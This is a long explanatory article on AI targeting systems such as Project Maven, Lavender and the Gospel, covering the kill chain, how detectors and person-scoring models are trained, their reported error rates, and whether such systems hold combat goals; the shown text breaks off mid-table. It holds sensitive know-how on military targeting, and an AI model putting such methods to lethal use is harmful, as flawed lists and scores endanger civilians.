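# AI targeting systems and the question of whether they have combat goals

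## The path from sensor to strike, and three meanings of "objective"

AI targeting systems are computer programs that help armed forces find, identify and attack people and objects. Most use machine learning, in which developers adjust a model on many examples until its outputs are close to the ones they want. Some pick out vehicles in drone video, and some score people as suspected fighters. Others merge reports from many sensors into one picture (data fusion) or steer a drone during the last stretch of its flight. Armed forces keep many details secret, so much of what the public knows comes from journalists' interviews, company advertising and official statements.

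The best-known cases come from three countries. The United States has Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began with finding objects in drone video, and the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and helps staff match weapons to targets. Israel has Lavender, which ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat, and the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Ukraine has drones with modules that keep them on target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. It also has Delta, a command-and-control platform whose targeting models learn from real battlefield data, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*.

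Whether any of these systems has a combat goal of its own depends partly on which stage or stages of an attack it handles, and partly on what "goal" means.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Its usual US form has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This list grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" came later, and that General John Jumper set the aim of getting bombs on target less than ten minutes after the order to scan.

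The official description of the path from sensor to strike is in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. A revision released on 1 May 2026 has 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm, according to the Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The steps in an earlier edition are easiest to follow through an invented case. A drone is watching a country road when a covered truck, which may carry a rocket launcher, turns off into some trees near a farmhouse.

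The first step is find. Before the drone takes off, commanders say what they are looking for and where. Under doctrine, they should not send out sensors without some idea of what they may collect. The drone's video then passes through a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, usually with a score. This one draws a box around the truck and labels it. If the score is above a threshold that people have chosen, the truck appears on an analyst's screen, and the analyst dismisses it or forwards it for a closer look.

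Fixing the truck means establishing what and where it is well enough to permit an attack. Software can work out its coordinates by comparing the video with older images that contain known landmarks, and can link the truck to a radio signal that another aircraft picked up at the same spot. People have to decide whether to divert a second sensor from its planned job and whether the evidence amounts to positive identification under the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how forces may fight.

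When the truck drives off, tracking software links its image from one frame to the next and estimates where it will come out from behind a barn. If the track breaks, the staff go back to fixing the truck's location, or even to finding the truck again. They can also run the recording backwards to see where the truck came from, which is especially useful, according to the doctrine, in campaigns like those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

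The fourth step, confusingly named "target", includes the main decision. Staff decide what effect they want, check the truck against the no-strike list, estimate the harm to the farmhouse and check whether an attack would comply with the law of war. Software can list the aircraft within range that have enough fuel and a suitable weapon, run the damage estimate and rank the options. An authorized person then approves or refuses the attack. This can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

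In the engage step, people confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. After release, software may steer the weapon, including during its final approach (terminal guidance). Sensors then collect new data on the target, software can compare images from before and after the strike, and people decide whether to strike again. Assessing the result can be difficult. After the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, experts had to visit sites in person to tell destroyed Serb vehicles from decoys.

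Benitez (2017), a US Air Force weapons officer, pointed out in *It's About Time* that better sensors had blurred the steps in this list together, and that a single armed drone, with its ground station and the right permission, could perform all of them. A joint force commander may delegate the authority to engage to the air commander, who may pass it to a division chief in the operations centre, and aircrews can receive it along with criteria for releasing a weapon. These are all people, though, and the doctrine describes targeting as "a command function". Under that doctrine, a target such as the truck matters only so far as hitting it serves what the commander is trying to achieve.

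None of this limits how much of the work software does. In 2000 Jumper was already looking forward to a program that would propose how to package an air operation and then prompt the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?" In 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, or roughly one target every three minutes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed the declaration and also quotes the retired general David Deptula, who sees the critical distinction as between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The figure alone doesn't show which of the two happened, because it gives the pace of the whole chain without identifying which steps the software carried out.

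### Decision support, and why "military AI" covers unlike things

Most of the software in the truck example is decision support, which informs or recommends a choice that a person formally makes. Such systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns learned from data. Makers of targeting tools tend to stress the human role. One of them, Burgos-Herrera, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the AI informs the decision-makers and that targeting is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". This vendor's statement describes the tool's intended use, which may differ from how people use it under pressure.

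An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage a target without human input at the time. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* distinguishes the two technologies, particularly by the phases of the targeting cycle in which forces use them.

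Wood and colleagues go further and argue that debates should drop the word "AI" as far as possible. They sort military systems into four loose families but don't claim the list is complete.

| Family | Kinds of work | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Processing intelligence, nominating targets | Lavender's ranking of people by a risk score |
| Autonomous targeting and engagement | "Last mile" autonomy, whole missions, swarms | Centaur, a program from the German firm Helsing that flew a Gripen fighter in a test against a piloted one |
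| Process optimisation | Maintenance, aerial refuelling, war games | PANDA, a US Air Force tool for predictive maintenance |
| Bureaucracy | Searching regulations, e-mail, reports | GAMECHANGER, a search tool for Pentagon policy documents |

They argue for the split because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition may work worse for some ethnic groups. A program that transcribes intercepted radio doesn't process faces, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A maintenance model may learn too little about the worst faults, because aircraft lost in catastrophic failures often leave no data behind.

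The same holds for goals. A search engine for regulations is very unlikely to have a wish to kill. Centaur is a more serious candidate because it learned air combat through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program according to the rewards its actions earn, and because it had full control of the aircraft's flight and fighting during the test, with a human supervisor on board. Giving one answer for both systems because they are both "military AI" would be wrong about at least one of them.

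The public seems to draw only some of these distinctions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Respondents hardly distinguished between most of the uses, except for fully autonomous lethal force, which had the least support in every country. The paper describes such systems as an edge case among military uses of AI.

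### Three things called an objective

In military doctrine, an objective is something a commander intends to achieve. People who write about software use the word for three other things, and a spam filter can show how they differ.

A spam filter's training objective is the quantity that the developers' procedure minimises or maximises as it adjusts the model. The developers collect messages that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. One common formula takes the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct label. Under this formula, a spam message that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3. Training gradually changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. After training, the filter can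 run for years without anyone computing the penalty again.

The assigned function is the job that designers and users give the filter, which is to protect an inbox. The formula doesn't include an inbox, and the function can change while the model stays the same. For example, a researcher who collects fraudulent messages could run the same filter and keep what it catches. The threshold also depends on the assigned function. An office that worries about losing a real invoice will set it high, accepting more junk to get fewer false positives (good messages marked as spam).

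A goal is an outcome that a system itself selects its actions to bring about, changing them when circumstances change. An agent is a system that acts on such goals. The spam filter was trained to reduce labelling errors, and its function is to protect an inbox, but it has no goals. When spammers change their wording, its errors rise, and it doesn't collect newer examples or try another method. People have to notice the errors and retrain it.

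The truck detector can be described in the same terms. Its training may reward only agreement with boxes and labels that people drew on old images. Its function may be to help find rocket launchers, but a different staff could use the same model to count civilian traffic and keep strikes away from it, so its deadliness depends on its use. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that, in decision support, a system that processes intelligence and one that nominates targets can make exactly the same mistake, but the significance of the output differs.

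Definitions of AI can blur these distinctions. Wood and colleagues adopt one from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which describes an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". They prefer it to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, in which AI is the building of agents that do the right thing according to the objective people provide, because a toaster also does the right thing when it toasts bread. The toaster example is a good reason not to see agents everywhere. But neither definition can show that a weapon lacks goals. In both, people supply the objective, and that doesn't determine whether the system pursues it. A soldier ordered to take a bridge did not choose that aim but still pursues it, finding another way across if the first fails.

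### The orthogonality thesis and the two rival answers

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any degree of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. "Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a very intelligent agent a particular goal would not necessarily be easy in practice.

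Military AI enters this debate because it seems to prove that people would build a clever machine with a terrible goal, if such a machine can have any goal at all. Armed forces are paying for machines that help to kill. But this supports the conclusion only if the machines have the lethal goal themselves, rather than serving people who have it. Bostrom gives a reason to be careful about assuming that they do. He writes that for an agent to "have" motivations, these may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes, and he warns against reading motives into machines, as when a driver says that the car didn't want to start.

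One answer is that the combat goal lies with people. Commanders choose the ends, developers choose the training objective, and users set thresholds and approve strikes. On this view, a targeting model is like a spam filter, but used for a far more dangerous task. The doctrine's account of targeting fits this view well, at least as a description of how the process should run.

The rival answer is that some parts, or the whole, do pursue a combat goal. A weapon that follows a swerving truck changes its movements to bring about a hit, and it is not obvious that this counts for nothing just because a person picked the truck. Wood and colleagues also describe systems, mostly still in development, that would receive a broad goal and then make and carry out their own plan of attack. As for the whole, the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes "distributed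 agency" across many places and networked systems as a foundational challenge that straightforward fixes will not remove. Someone who takes that view can accept that humans gave every order and still doubt that humans alone did the choosing, since software had already shaped what they saw and which options they compared.

The answer can differ between parts of the same system. The detector that found the truck may be no more of an agent than the spam filter, even if the weapon that chases the truck comes closer to being one.

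## Finding objects in imagery: Project Maven's detectors

Project Maven began with the kind of software that put a box around the truck in the invented example. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He assigned a new team to automate some of the review of drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS), starting with "object detection, classification, and alerts" and adding new software in 90-day sprints. The words "target" and "strike" don't appear in the memo.

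The Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded. Nobody looked at most of the footage. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars or people on a screen and typing the counts into a spreadsheet. AI experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and put no lives at risk, and counting cars seemed to fit.

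The team started with six members, none of them AI experts. Its chief was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer. In a 2017 talk covered in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor said he hoped one analyst would eventually be able to do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon.

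The founders' private aims went further, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed Cukor at length. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) writes that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. She told The Wire China that for several years even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting". These recollections come from years later, when AI targeting had become something to take credit for, but they fit what the project went on to build. By this account, the people who ordered the detector had a more lethal use in mind than the modest function assigned to it in public.

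### Google's exit, and who took over

Cukor wanted Google to write the algorithms that find objects in video and to build a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which staff could see what the algorithms had found. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor got no response from Google's research lab DeepMind and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers.

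*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the contract in 2018, and that several engineers resigned. The letter asked Google to cancel the project and to promise never to build warfare technology. According to Manson in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), the workers worried that software that recognises a cat could also learn to recognise a tank, and that somebody might then blow up the tank, or people mistaken for its crew. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it has since dropped those restrictions.

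Different companies took over the two jobs. Cukor phoned Palantir, a data-analysis company, and asked it to build the map. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse data rather than make a handsome interface, but it developed a pilot over about six months in competition with other firms. Pigman dates Palantir's arrival to 2024, which looks like a mistake, since both Manson and the Washington think tank CSIS place it soon after Google left.

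Project Maven has used multiple algorithms, and their performance has varied. A small company called Xnor.ai continued work on Google's algorithms until Apple bought the company and ended the work. Amazon and Microsoft became major suppliers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the contractor ECS Federal brought firms in and out of the project, sometimes giving several of them the same task to see whose approach worked best.

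The map became the Maven Smart System, which people now often call "Maven". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reserves that name for the wider Pentagon programme, which includes the models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays their detections alongside other data. The models and the platform can fail independently, as when a model misses a tank or the platform recommends an unsuitable aircraft for a tank that was correctly detected.

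### How a detector learns to draw a box

People label the images used to train a detector. In each video frame, a labeller draws a rectangle around each object of interest and picks a class, such as "truck", from a list. Allen reported that people had to label more than 150,000 images for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. The work was dull and the results were uneven. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies. By 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government and took over Maven's vision models in 2022, had a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

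The model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in an image and puts out many candidate boxes. Each box comes with a score between 0 and 1 for every class on the list, and for "background", meaning that there is nothing of interest in it. Training compares these boxes with the ones people drew and computes a penalty, called the loss. Maven's suppliers may each use their own variant, but a simple textbook version for one candidate box looks like this:

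loss = −log(*p*) + *λ* × (1 − *overlap*)

Here *p* is the model's score for the correct class, and the first term is the same penalty as in the spam filter.

The second term penalises a misplaced box. *Overlap* is the area shared by the model's box and the labeller's box, divided by the total area the two cover together. It is 1 when the boxes match exactly and 0 when they don't touch. If the candidate contains only background, there is no correct box to compare it with, so this term is omitted. Developers choose the weight *λ* (lambda), which sets how much a misplaced box matters compared with a wrong class.

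Suppose a labeller drew a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high around a truck. The model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, and gives "truck" a score of 0.7. The boxes share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6. With *λ* set to 1, the loss is about 0.36 for the class plus 0.4 for the position, or 0.76. The training procedure calculates which small changes to the network's values would reduce the loss, makes them, and repeats this with more images. After many rounds the model might score the same truck at 0.95 with an overlap of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.15.

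This formula has no term for a strike, an enemy or a war aim. If one truck is carrying flour and another is carrying rockets, and the labeller marked both as "truck", the same output gets the same penalty for both. The loss does not depend on whether anyone later attacked them.

If a developer added a class called "enemy vehicle", the training procedure would treat it as another entry in the list of classes, despite the word "enemy". The loss would measure how well the model reproduced the labeller's judgement about which vehicles were hostile, and destroying one of those vehicles would not lower the loss.

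The military purpose of the detectors lies in the choice of labels. Cukor's team began with 38 classes of object that the Pentagon needed to detect, especially in the fight against ISIS. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, explains in *Sensing the Threat* that finer lists serve more lethal purposes. An intelligence analyst often only needs to know that an object is a tank, while someone planning an attack may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two models of Russian tank. If every label reads "tank", training doesn't penalize the model for confusing the two, and it may never learn to separate them. Developers can also multiply the penalty for certain mistakes, so that a missed rocket launcher counts ten times as much as a missed car. The penalties then reflect a commander's priorities, but the model is still being trained to match labels.

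The detector doesn't have the goal of a low loss either. As with the spam filter, training has usually finished before the detector sees any live video, and the detector does nothing to make the next image easier.

### From the score to the analyst's screen

When the detector runs on new video, other software discards boxes whose scores fall below a threshold, merges those that seem to show the same object and draws the remaining boxes on the screen. With a lower threshold, analysts see boxes around more of the real trucks, but also around more bushes and sheds that look like trucks.

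Maven's early users in Somalia had trouble with object detection. Manson told Hendrix that the project went there partly because a failure would upset fewer people and partly because a team member knew a commander. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. The analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it.

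The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the analysts and adjust how they used the software. The shape of the software's markings mattered because a solid blob could cover whatever a person was carrying on the shoulder, possibly a weapon, while an outlined box left it visible. Eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in some bushes whom no analyst had noticed, which won over some of the sceptics. That one detection doesn't show how many other people the software missed, or how often it marked bushes where no one was hiding.

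A score is also easy to misread. A box with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right only if developers have checked that about nine in ten such boxes are right, and the check holds only in conditions like those they tested. Pierson writes that US intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on handling confidence scores and uncertainty, and so tend to check everything by hand.

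### How accurate the detectors have been

The early public figures come from journalists and a trade magazine. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure from the first trials that the news site Defense One had reported. The others come from Manson's reporting for Bloomberg and her interview with The Wire China.

| Place and date | Conditions | Reported accuracy | Source |
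|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | People, vehicles and types of building in drone video, a week into trials | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Philippines, apparently before 2022 | Unfamiliar objects, mostly green background | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Snow and Russian tanks, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported February 2024 | Tanks | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | Bloomberg |
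| Same report | Snow, cloud or a new type of object | As low as 30% | Bloomberg |

These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and computer vision has improved since. They are also hard to compare, because "accuracy" can mean several things. If a valley contains 100 tanks, a detector that finds 60 of them could be called 60% accurate, but so could one that draws 100 boxes, 60 of which contain tanks. If the first detector also boxed 500 haystacks, it would be much less useful than its score suggests. The published figures don't include counts of false positives, and lowering the detection threshold would change them. The 80% from 2017 is especially doubtful as a general measure, since an expert who worked on testing Maven in its early days told Manson that it was "really not very good at all".

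The Maven team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Its members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas that no human team could cover. They had a point. If 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over 10,000 images and analysts have time for only 1,000 images, they will find about 84 of the 100 tanks in them at the human rate. Software that searches all 10,000 images at its lower rate will find about 600. But analysts then have to check every detection, and enough false positives will leave them as overworked as before.

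Newer evidence of improvement is mixed. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 the team could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said in 2026 that "accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be". Some of these algorithms have to run on small drone boats, where a drop of spray on a single camera lens can interrupt the tracking.

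Pierson, whose information runs to January 2026, is more positive, calling computer vision mature and writing that analysts treat it as merely advisory even when models outperform people working alone. But Pierson is arguing for wider adoption and doesn't give error rates. The two accounts may be about different tasks, since spotting a change at a known base in a clear satellite image is much easier than telling one warship from another through spray.

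An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. That is an important change in what armed forces can do, but the figure doesn't measure what share of the detections were correct.

### When the world stops looking like the training data

Most of Maven's early footage came from the Middle East, where US drones were already flying. Desert was therefore the easier terrain for its detectors, although the team took a while to get good results even there. The detectors' performance collapsed when they were used outside the desert.

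The loss formula helps explain why, because training rewards anything that helps the model match the labels in its training images. If nearly every truck in those images is a dark shape on pale sand, the model can do well by relying on that contrast, without learning the features that distinguish trucks from other objects. The contrast disappears when the same truck is on dark green grass. The model will still produce scores, because that is all it can do with an image, and some of them may be high. Unless developers add a separate check, nothing on the screen will warn the analyst that the training data had no images like this one.

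In Ukraine, snow altered the background, and Russian tanks were unfamiliar objects. The algorithms also couldn't tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. A detector with the label "tank" but no separate label for destroyed tanks would fail this way even in perfect weather.

People had to fix the detectors. US staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and overnight retraining. The scores began to recover, but it took time, and delay is most dangerous in the opening days of a war. On a smaller scale, according to Probasco, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was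 doing worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop.

The detectors themselves did nothing about the snow, just as a spam filter does nothing when spammers change their wording. This is the clearest reason to think they have no combat goal.

Opponents can deliberately make the problem worse with camouflage. Allen warned in 2017 that changes to an image too small for a person to see could reliably fool a vision system. Cruder methods can also work, such as netting, paint or extra equipment that changes a vehicle's outline. Pierson writes that labels for targeting need constant updating as new variants and camouflage appear, but secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the images they would need. An enemy crew can repaint a tank in an afternoon, but the people responsible for the detector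 then have to discover that it is missing tanks, get pictures of the new paint, label them and retrain the model.

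## Scoring people and proposing buildings: Lavender and the Gospel

An analyst can check the label "truck" by looking at the picture again, but nobody can tell by looking at a man whether he belongs to an armed group, and members usually try to hide it. According to several news investigations and one of its own officers, Israeli intelligence has built software to find members of armed groups from records of how people communicate, move and associate. The Israeli military disputes much of this description.

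Lavender scores people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings. Journalists have also described a third tool, "Where's Daddy?", which follows people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them appears to be at home. In the kill chain, Lavender and the Gospel help find targets, and "Where's Daddy?" helps fix their location.

### What journalists found and what the military says

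Most of the details come from anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, produced with its sister publication Local Call in November 2023, described the Gospel using accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. About four months later, *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) revealed the other two tools in the same outlets, relying on six officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Guardian also covered Lavender, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian's story isn't independent confirmation.

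Stronger support came in December 2024 from The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, and from The New York Times. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on the Times's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. All the outlets protected their sources' names, so readers can't rule out that some of these people also spoke to +972.

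The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian, writing that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, says that the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the IDF's rules, neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

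The word "database" may be accurate but incomplete. One program can compute a person's score and another can store it. Kingsley's sources also described Lavender as a database, one of several that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants.

The reply to the Guardian went further and denied that the IDF uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a talk given at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by "Colonel Yoav", who led the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported at the time that he credited AI with helping to detect Hamas rocket units during the 2021 war in Gaza. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the talk, in which the colonel described a machine that learns from lists of known militants and rates other people by how closely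 they resemble those militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Human Rights Watch (2024) also studied the presentation and believes that the tool was either Lavender or one built on the same technology.

The IDF could have stopped using that tool before the war, or it could mean something narrow by "predict". But three people familiar with the systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score for the likelihood of membership. So there is strong evidence that Israeli intelligence had software for scoring people. It is less certain how much analysts relied on the scores, and this seems to have differed between units. Three officers told Kingsley that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The IDF answered that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it.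 These statements could both be true, since some units may not have followed the policy.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Critics have judged the systems without that access. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) repeats the label "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" for Lavender, but explains it as a system whose efficiency serves a state policy, so even this very harsh description attributes the aim to the state.

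### The Gospel

The Washington Post describes the Gospel as machine-learning software built on top of hundreds of predictive algorithms, which lets soldiers query a huge store of intelligence known as "the pool". The inputs include intercepted messages, satellite images, social networks, and signals from drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors. The software then recommends targets, for example by giving the coordinates of a tunnel or a rocket. If an analyst approves a recommendation, a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the military's store of places and people that it may attack.

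One of the algorithms works much like Maven's detectors. Developers trained it to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas militants used to hide the digging when they buried a rocket. A former officer told the newspaper that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

Other inputs are harder to interpret. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and software for sorting intercepted conversations couldn't distinguish those calls from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language tools failed to interpret important slang correctly. A model that uses their output will also take in these mistakes.

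The Gospel's recommendations can depend on judgements about people, although the usual summary is that the Gospel handles buildings and Lavender handles people. According to +972 Magazine, the Gospel also recommends attacks on the private homes of suspected operatives. If the judgement about the person is wrong, so is the choice of house. The Washington Post also reports that the Gospel received estimates from the various algorithms.

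Human Rights Watch lists four kinds of target that the Gospel identifies, among them "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. But +972 Magazine, which set out these categories in 2023, used them for everything that Israeli aircraft were striking, not specifically for the software's output. This distinction bears on who chose the objective, because an image model can learn what a hidden launch pit looks like, but "power target" describes an effect that commanders want, and someone has to decide that striking a given tower block would produce it.

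The Gospel's training objective is known only from hints. Northeast Herald's *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an IDF statement that the goal is "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A former official told The Washington Post that the idea was to train AI to imitate a targeting officer's work. If these descriptions are right, the software is judged by how well it agrees with analysts, so it would learn any systematic errors they made and repeat them much faster.

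The speed is well attested. Former IDF chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war the machine produced 100 in a day. These figures compare slow peacetime research with wartime output, and they count all proposed targets, whether or not they were correct. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the IDF claims the Gospel has reduced civilian casualties, while critics call the system unproven at best.

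The IDF has kept building such systems. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the military data unit Matzpen, says that in the 2026 war with Iran everyone from headquarters to the soldier at the front had the same system with the same data. He is describing data fusion rather than a system that scores people, but his account suggests that a mistaken entry can now reach soldiers at the front.

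### How Lavender learns from a list

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the colonel's presentation as positive-unlabelled learning, a way to train a model when the only labelled examples are positive ones. A spam filter, by contrast, usually learns from both messages labelled as spam and messages labelled as good mail. Intelligence officers looking for members of an armed group know some members, but a person who isn't on their list may be a civilian or a member they haven't discovered.

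Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, according to Abraham's sources, and turns it into "features" for each person, or characteristics that may be informative. In 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, published a book under a pen name that gives examples of features for a similar "target machine", including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The Washington Post's sources listed much the same factors for Lavender, as well as being named in Hamas files.

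In the simplest version of the method, developers train a classifier to tell the people on the list from everyone else. They can use the same penalty as for the spam filter. After training, the classifier's score estimates the probability that a person with a given record is on the list.

That isn't the same as being a member. The computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to get from one to the other. Suppose the list is a random sample of the members, so that every member has the same chance, *c*, of being on it, whatever their record looks like. Then, for people with any given record:

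chance of being on the list = *c* × chance of being a member

For an invented group with 30,000 members, 6,000 of them on the list, *c* is 0.2. If 15% of the people with a certain pattern of calls and movements are on the list, the chance that any one of them is a member is 0.15 divided by 0.2, or 75%. The developers could rank people correctly without knowing *c*, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order.

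Lavender reportedly rates people from 1 to 100. A rating of 75 might mean a 75% chance of membership, or only that the person ranks above someone rated 74, and the difference matters to an officer considering an attack.

Like the loss for Maven's detectors, this training objective has no term for an attack. Given a list of known stamp collectors, the same procedure could find other likely ones. Sariel's book says that people choose the features at first and that the machine later identifies more by itself. This would give the software better ways to match the list without letting it choose which list to match.

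### When the list is wrong

Elkan and Noto's formula depends on the list being a fair sample of the members, and Lavender's probably wasn't. A senior officer whom Abraham calls "B." said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. A list of the people it had tracked would over-represent commanders and people careless with their phones. A model trained on that list gives higher scores to people who resemble them, so it may give a high score to a commander's cousin who phones him every day and a low one to a junior fighter who rarely makes calls.

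The list may also have included people who were not fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Suppose the invented example also includes 2,000 rescue workers, none of them members, who all have the same distinctive pattern of calls, and 300 of them are on the list. Then 15% of the people with that pattern are on the list, and the formula gives each of the 2,000 a 75% chance of being a member.

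More training won't remove this error, because the loss is calculated as if the list were correct. It would penalize a model that correctly gave the 300 listed rescue workers low scores. The flaws in the list therefore become part of the training objective, and 300 mistakes by people lead to 2,000 by the model.

The errors that Abraham's sources remembered fit this pattern. They said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Some of the confusion was about who counts as an operative. One source asked whether the term covers a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who left the organisation years ago. Human Rights Watch adds that Israeli authorities use broad definitions of terrorist groups and have applied them to Palestinian human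 rights organisations in the West Bank. An algorithm cannot settle who should count, so whoever compiles the list does, perhaps without noticing.

War can also change what the features indicate. By November 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, according to UN figures that +972 Magazine cites, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Frequent moves and new phones may have helped identify militants in peacetime. If the model still counted them during the war, they would have made many ordinary families look more like militants. Snow caused the same problem for Maven's detectors, but an analyst can see snow in an image, while a score doesn't show that conditions have changed.

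### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong names

Even with a perfect list, a model that searches a whole population for a small group will flag many people who don't belong to it. In an example with invented numbers, a model scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members. It finds 90% of the members and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Members | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
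| Flagged | 27,000 | 9,700 | 36,700 |
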